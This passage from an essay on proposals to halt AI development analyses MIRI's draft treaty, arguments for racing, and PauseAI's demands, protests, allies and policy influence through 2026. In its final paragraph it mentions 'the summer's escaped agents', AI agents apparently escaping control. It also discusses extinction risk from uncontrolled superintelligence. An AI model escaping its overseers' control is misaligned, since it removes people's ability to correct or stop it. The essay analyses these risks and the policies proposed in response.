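This case is much easier to accept than the book's, and it justifies drastic action, but it doesn't show that a halt has to last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want to prepare for a longer one because alignment may turn out to be very hard, which is also a point of dispute over the book.

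A lower estimate of the risk also makes the treaty harder to keep. In the two-state model of the race, a government that sees less danger needs more assurance that its rival will hold back. Governments that joined because of a 10% risk would therefore need very good inspections, but the draft is weakest at finding small, secret projects.

### The case for staying ahead

Amodei made the best-known case for racing in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by building it fast and keeping chips from their adversaries, then to use that lead to win over other countries. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security. Elon Musk has suggested that he is in the race because others would build superintelligence without him. Anthropic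 promised in 2023 to pause if it could not make its models safe, but dropped the promise in 2026. The company said a pause made no sense while its rivals raced on, according to a paraphrase by an opponent, MIRI, on its campaign website *Do not accept*.

Scher and colleagues agree that stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they conclude that a halt has to be worldwide. A supporter of Amodei's plan could reply that a leading country can use its lead for safety work, while a treaty may never come, though six months is very little time if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks.

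Whether China would agree is uncertain. In a memo last updated in October 2026, MIRI collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and found a consistent willingness since at least 2017 to engage on governing AI. Letting American inspectors into Chinese data centers would be a much larger concession than talking about governance.

MIRI admits that its draft treaty would give up America's lead. That may concede too much, since American companies could keep running their existing models and Chinese companies could not legally train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, which matters only if somebody can control the AI that the race would produce.

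### Lost benefits and abuse of power

A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. The exceptions for medicine and other narrow uses would preserve some of these, but many would come from general-purpose models. MIRI regards the benefits as postponed, but someone who dies during the halt of a disease that AI would have cured loses them for good. How much this matters depends on the length of the halt and the size of the risk, so someone who doubts the danger will reasonably think a halt gives up too much.

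Under the treaty, governments would gain new powers over their citizens. They would track where AI researchers work, interview them and prosecute those who did forbidden research. A footnote raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of his 28 mechanisms for political repression. The United States and China could also amend the treaty's rules without the consent of the other countries bound by them.

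Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it to between one and ten people. This is a good answer to anyone who expects alignment to succeed, but it has less force coming from people who expect it to fail, since nobody would then control the machine. Scher and colleagues also propose to limit abuse through narrow powers, openness and oversight by several countries. These safeguards would be weakest in countries that already repress their citizens, including China, which would be one of the two countries in charge.

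### How far politicians and companies have moved

MIRI says that the political will for its treaty does not exist, but that leaders who understood the danger would find the will. It thinks a near miss or a surge of public support could change things quickly, and it suggests starting small. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up hotlines and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

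In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. But the statement set no limit on training and did not say who would enforce the ban. The campaign has since spread well beyond AI researchers. American unions for teachers and actors and a group of Christian leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

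Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that bills followed in two countries. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) explains that it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill comes closest to what MIRI wants, but Congress has not passed it, and an American law could not stop anyone in China. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI counts more than 100 lawmakers among its supporters.

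On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They accept that some steps may be too dangerous to take, but still plan to keep building more capable models. They suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

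Also on November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Some of this resembles the early steps MIRI proposes, but governments could sign such a compact and still let companies train larger models.

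MIRI has turned to the general public. In November 2026 it launched *Do not accept* with the agency Don't Panic, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign presents the race as terms that AI companies have signed everyone up to. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the film never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, so it persuades viewers only that extinction is bad. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI ruled out investing in demonstrations, but it now asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

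## PauseAI's demands and protests since 2023

PauseAI organized demonstrations, while MIRI stayed out of them. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 and took its name from the six-month letter. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Its largest single funder is now the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

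PauseAI began as a network of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. In December 2025 a small paid team took over from a leadership group of about twenty people. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then built up PauseAI France without pay. Meindertsma sits on the board. PauseAI Global coordinates more than fifteen national groups, which run their own campaigns but must accept a common charter. PauseAI Global can revoke their right to use the name. PauseAI US, led by the evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore, is a separate organization.

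PauseAI runs on very little money. PauseAI Global spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and the middle of 2026, when it had enough left to last until October. PauseAI UK, which holds the biggest protests, costs about £100,000 a year to run.

### What PauseAI wants governments to stop

PauseAI wants a pause in training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It has revised the details several times. In October 2024, its proposal covered systems more powerful than GPT-4 (PauseAI, 2024). In February 2025, it replaced that threshold with a pause on any general model that had more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (PauseAI, 2025). Narrow systems, such as those that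 look for cancer in scans, would be exempt.

PauseAI's limit on computing is ten times as high as MIRI's. DeepSeek-V3, which was too big for MIRI's draft, would have stayed well below PauseAI's limit. Like MIRI's limits, PauseAI's weakens as algorithms improve. At the rate MIRI assumes, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. The exam score is meant to catch such models, but a company would have to predict the score before training, and could evade the rule by leaving exam subjects out of the training data.

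In the April 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2026) proposes an international AI Safety Agency, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. It would track chips, inspect data centers and chip factories, monitor energy use and money flows, and encourage whistleblowers. Under the 2025 version, the agency would also have to approve new training runs above a certain size (PauseAI suggested a billion parameters) and test models before release. Like MIRI, PauseAI would restrict the publication of more efficient training methods.

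Under PauseAI's proposal, training could resume only if developers could guarantee that a system was safe. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible. If it is, PauseAI would never allow such training, so its pause could become the halt that MIRI wants. PauseAI does not define what would count as a guarantee. Regulators of aircraft and reactors tolerate a very low rate of accidents, and a government would need to know whether PauseAI would too.

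Under the 2026 text, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of a superhuman AI, even a safe one, or object to the instructions and values its makers have given it. PauseAI UK defends this as bargaining power for countries that fear missing out on the benefits. It would also let a group of countries delay those benefits for everyone while they bargained.

PauseAI asks governments for an agreement because it doesn't expect any company or country to give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on. This is the problem in the two-state model of the race. In 2024 and 2025 PauseAI also urged the United States, or even California alone, to pause at once, though it thought only a global pause could last. It wants a faster way to make treaties, with no veto for any single country, but it also calls the participation of both the United States and China crucial. These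 positions conflict because a country whose participation is crucial can block the treaty by refusing to join.

### From two protesters to several hundred

Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, came to PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. PauseAI and its allies called protests for October 21 that year in seven places in six countries. The announcement, *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*, lists San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague and Melbourne among them. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) later reported that the protests had gone ahead and advertised another for November 1 at Bletchley Park, where Britain was hosting the first international summit on AI safety.

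These protests were small. Until about the spring of 2025, none held by PauseAI UK had drawn fifty people. Much of the public agreed with the cause, but few cared enough to attend. Campaign for AI Safety cites a British poll from the autumn of 2023, by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov, in which 60% supported a worldwide ban on AI smarter than humans.

In June 2025, a few dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's office. In August, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused the company of failing to keep its safety commitments. A much larger crowd marched around King's Cross in London on February 28, 2026, stopping outside the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI's press release put the number at more than 300. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and cites a figure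 of 500 for the whole day from Pull the Plug, which organized the march with PauseAI. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, mentions "thousands", which no other count supports.

On September 15, 2026, PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connects the protest to an Anthropic researcher's warning that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Miller thought 10% was somewhat optimistic without a pause, but expected humanity to survive because people would see the danger and stop.

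PauseAI UK returned to Downing Street on November 21 for what it called its largest rally so far, with a march that started at the BBC's headquarters. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports only hundreds, some carrying placards about the stupidest way to die. A 60-year-old marcher quoted in Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* called AI development a crazy race that nobody would win.

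PauseAI UK estimates that its protests double in size about every seven months. At that rate, a protest of 300 people in February would grow to roughly 700 in November, which fits the reports. One of the group's scenarios for success ends with a million people marching in Westminster. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years. Another November marcher told Anadolu that superintelligence might be only a year or two away. In the scenario, the march happens much sooner than the trend implies because of a serious but survivable AI disaster.

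### Asking chief executives to back a pause

The February marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step toward binding international rules. They did not ask any company to stop alone. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a statement warning of severe risk from AI, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already said he would support a pause in principle. The release does not quote Hassabis or give his conditions, and someone can support a pause in principle without ever stopping work.

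Anthropic gave a fuller answer in June 2026, though CNA's headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), overstates it. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause for a time, but that a pause would work only if several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped together under rules that everyone could verify. PauseAI largely agrees, but it treats the lack of such an agreement as a reason to campaign for one, whereas Anthropic had cited its rivals' racing as a reason to drop its own promise to pause. The November proposal by OpenAI's leaders for agreed limits on capability would let development continue.

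A chief executive gives up little by promising to stop if everyone else does. Rivals also have little reason to believe the promise without inspections, so it would not by itself do much to end the race. It might matter more in domestic politics, since a minister could hardly claim that a treaty would ruin an industry whose leaders had publicly asked for it.

### Allies who worry about jobs, art and data centers

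Many of the February marchers came for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Pull the Plug campaigns against the harm AI already does and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop it. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set up the group a few months earlier. Transformer's reporter heard a lot about data centers and their water use. One of three picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a license for each legitimate use of AI. Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, did worry about extinction and said he "wouldn't like to promote" it.

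Fournes told the crowd that people with very different concerns all agreed on the need to slow down. PauseAI has since used jobs to introduce the subject, in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists PauseAI among its endorsers, alongside the unions. According to PauseAI, people who came to the assembly after the February march because of present harms ended up favoring a pause of their own accord.

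Whether such an alliance helps depends on what the allies would accept. A government could satisfy many of the marchers by paying artists for their work, protecting some jobs and making data centers use less water, while companies went on training larger models. PauseAI knows this risk and worries about seeming hostile to technology in general. It considers its name a safeguard because the name contains its demand for a pause.

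Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is less worried about involving the public than some people in AI safety, who regard the public as a "wild and crazy god" that one might awaken. Grace argues that clumsy regulation would mostly slow AI down by accident, which would do little harm compared with regulating too little. This argument is persuasive for measures that affect the leading companies. But if protesters stopped every new data center in Britain, companies could still train their models in the United States or China.

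The two London groups still have separate messages. On December 5, 2026, two weeks after PauseAI's rally, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people on a separate march from the BBC to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons to march, but does not mention extinction. However, Mills did see placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

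### Stop AI and the rule against breaking the law

PauseAI is easy to confuse with Stop AI, a San Francisco group that held its own march on November 14, 2026. A separate coalition organized the October 20 walkout. Two former PauseAI activists started Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out". One of them was later arrested at OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers told police that the other had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and has always been committed to nonviolence.

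PauseAI allows only lawful, nonviolent protest. The rule came under scrutiny after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house on April 10, 2026. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. He had belonged to PauseAI's public Discord server, where he posted 34 messages in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never held a role in the group or attended an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

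Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames talk of extinction. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that young and anxious followers can become radicalized when prominent people keep insisting that everyone is about to die. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups. He warns that ignoring people's concerns can itself feed extremism.

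PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. That is plausible, but this case doesn't support it well. The suspect had found a peaceful movement and its moderators had warned him, but if he is guilty, neither was enough to stop him. The case doesn't prove Weiss-Blatt right either, since nobody knows what the suspect would have done without hearing about extinction, and thousands of people have heard the same message and done no more than march. A group that believes everyone's life is in danger can hardly keep quiet about it, so PauseAI has to rely on its rules and on how it presents the danger.

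### Have the protests changed any policy?

PauseAI believes that politicians who already agree with it need to see that voters care. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, gave this view some support at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, when she agreed with the group's position but asked for more public backing. PauseAI UK proposed a debate on AI safety that members of the British Parliament held in December 2025, and it drafted some of the speeches.

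There is much less evidence that it has changed what they do. The best candidate is Google's decision to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the August 2025 letter. One of the complaints behind the letter was that Google had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The letter may have contributed to the change, but the only evidence is the timing, and the signatures of 60 politicians probably had more influence than a few dozen protesters.

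On the day of the September protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government had to "heed the warnings" of people developing AI. Burnham's call for lasting human control came nine days after the November march. The summer's escaped agents and the alarm among AI researchers are more likely causes of both statements than the protests. They also seem to explain much of PauseAI's growth. When Foot asked why so many people had suddenly joined in September, Miller pointed to Jacob Coxon's warning.
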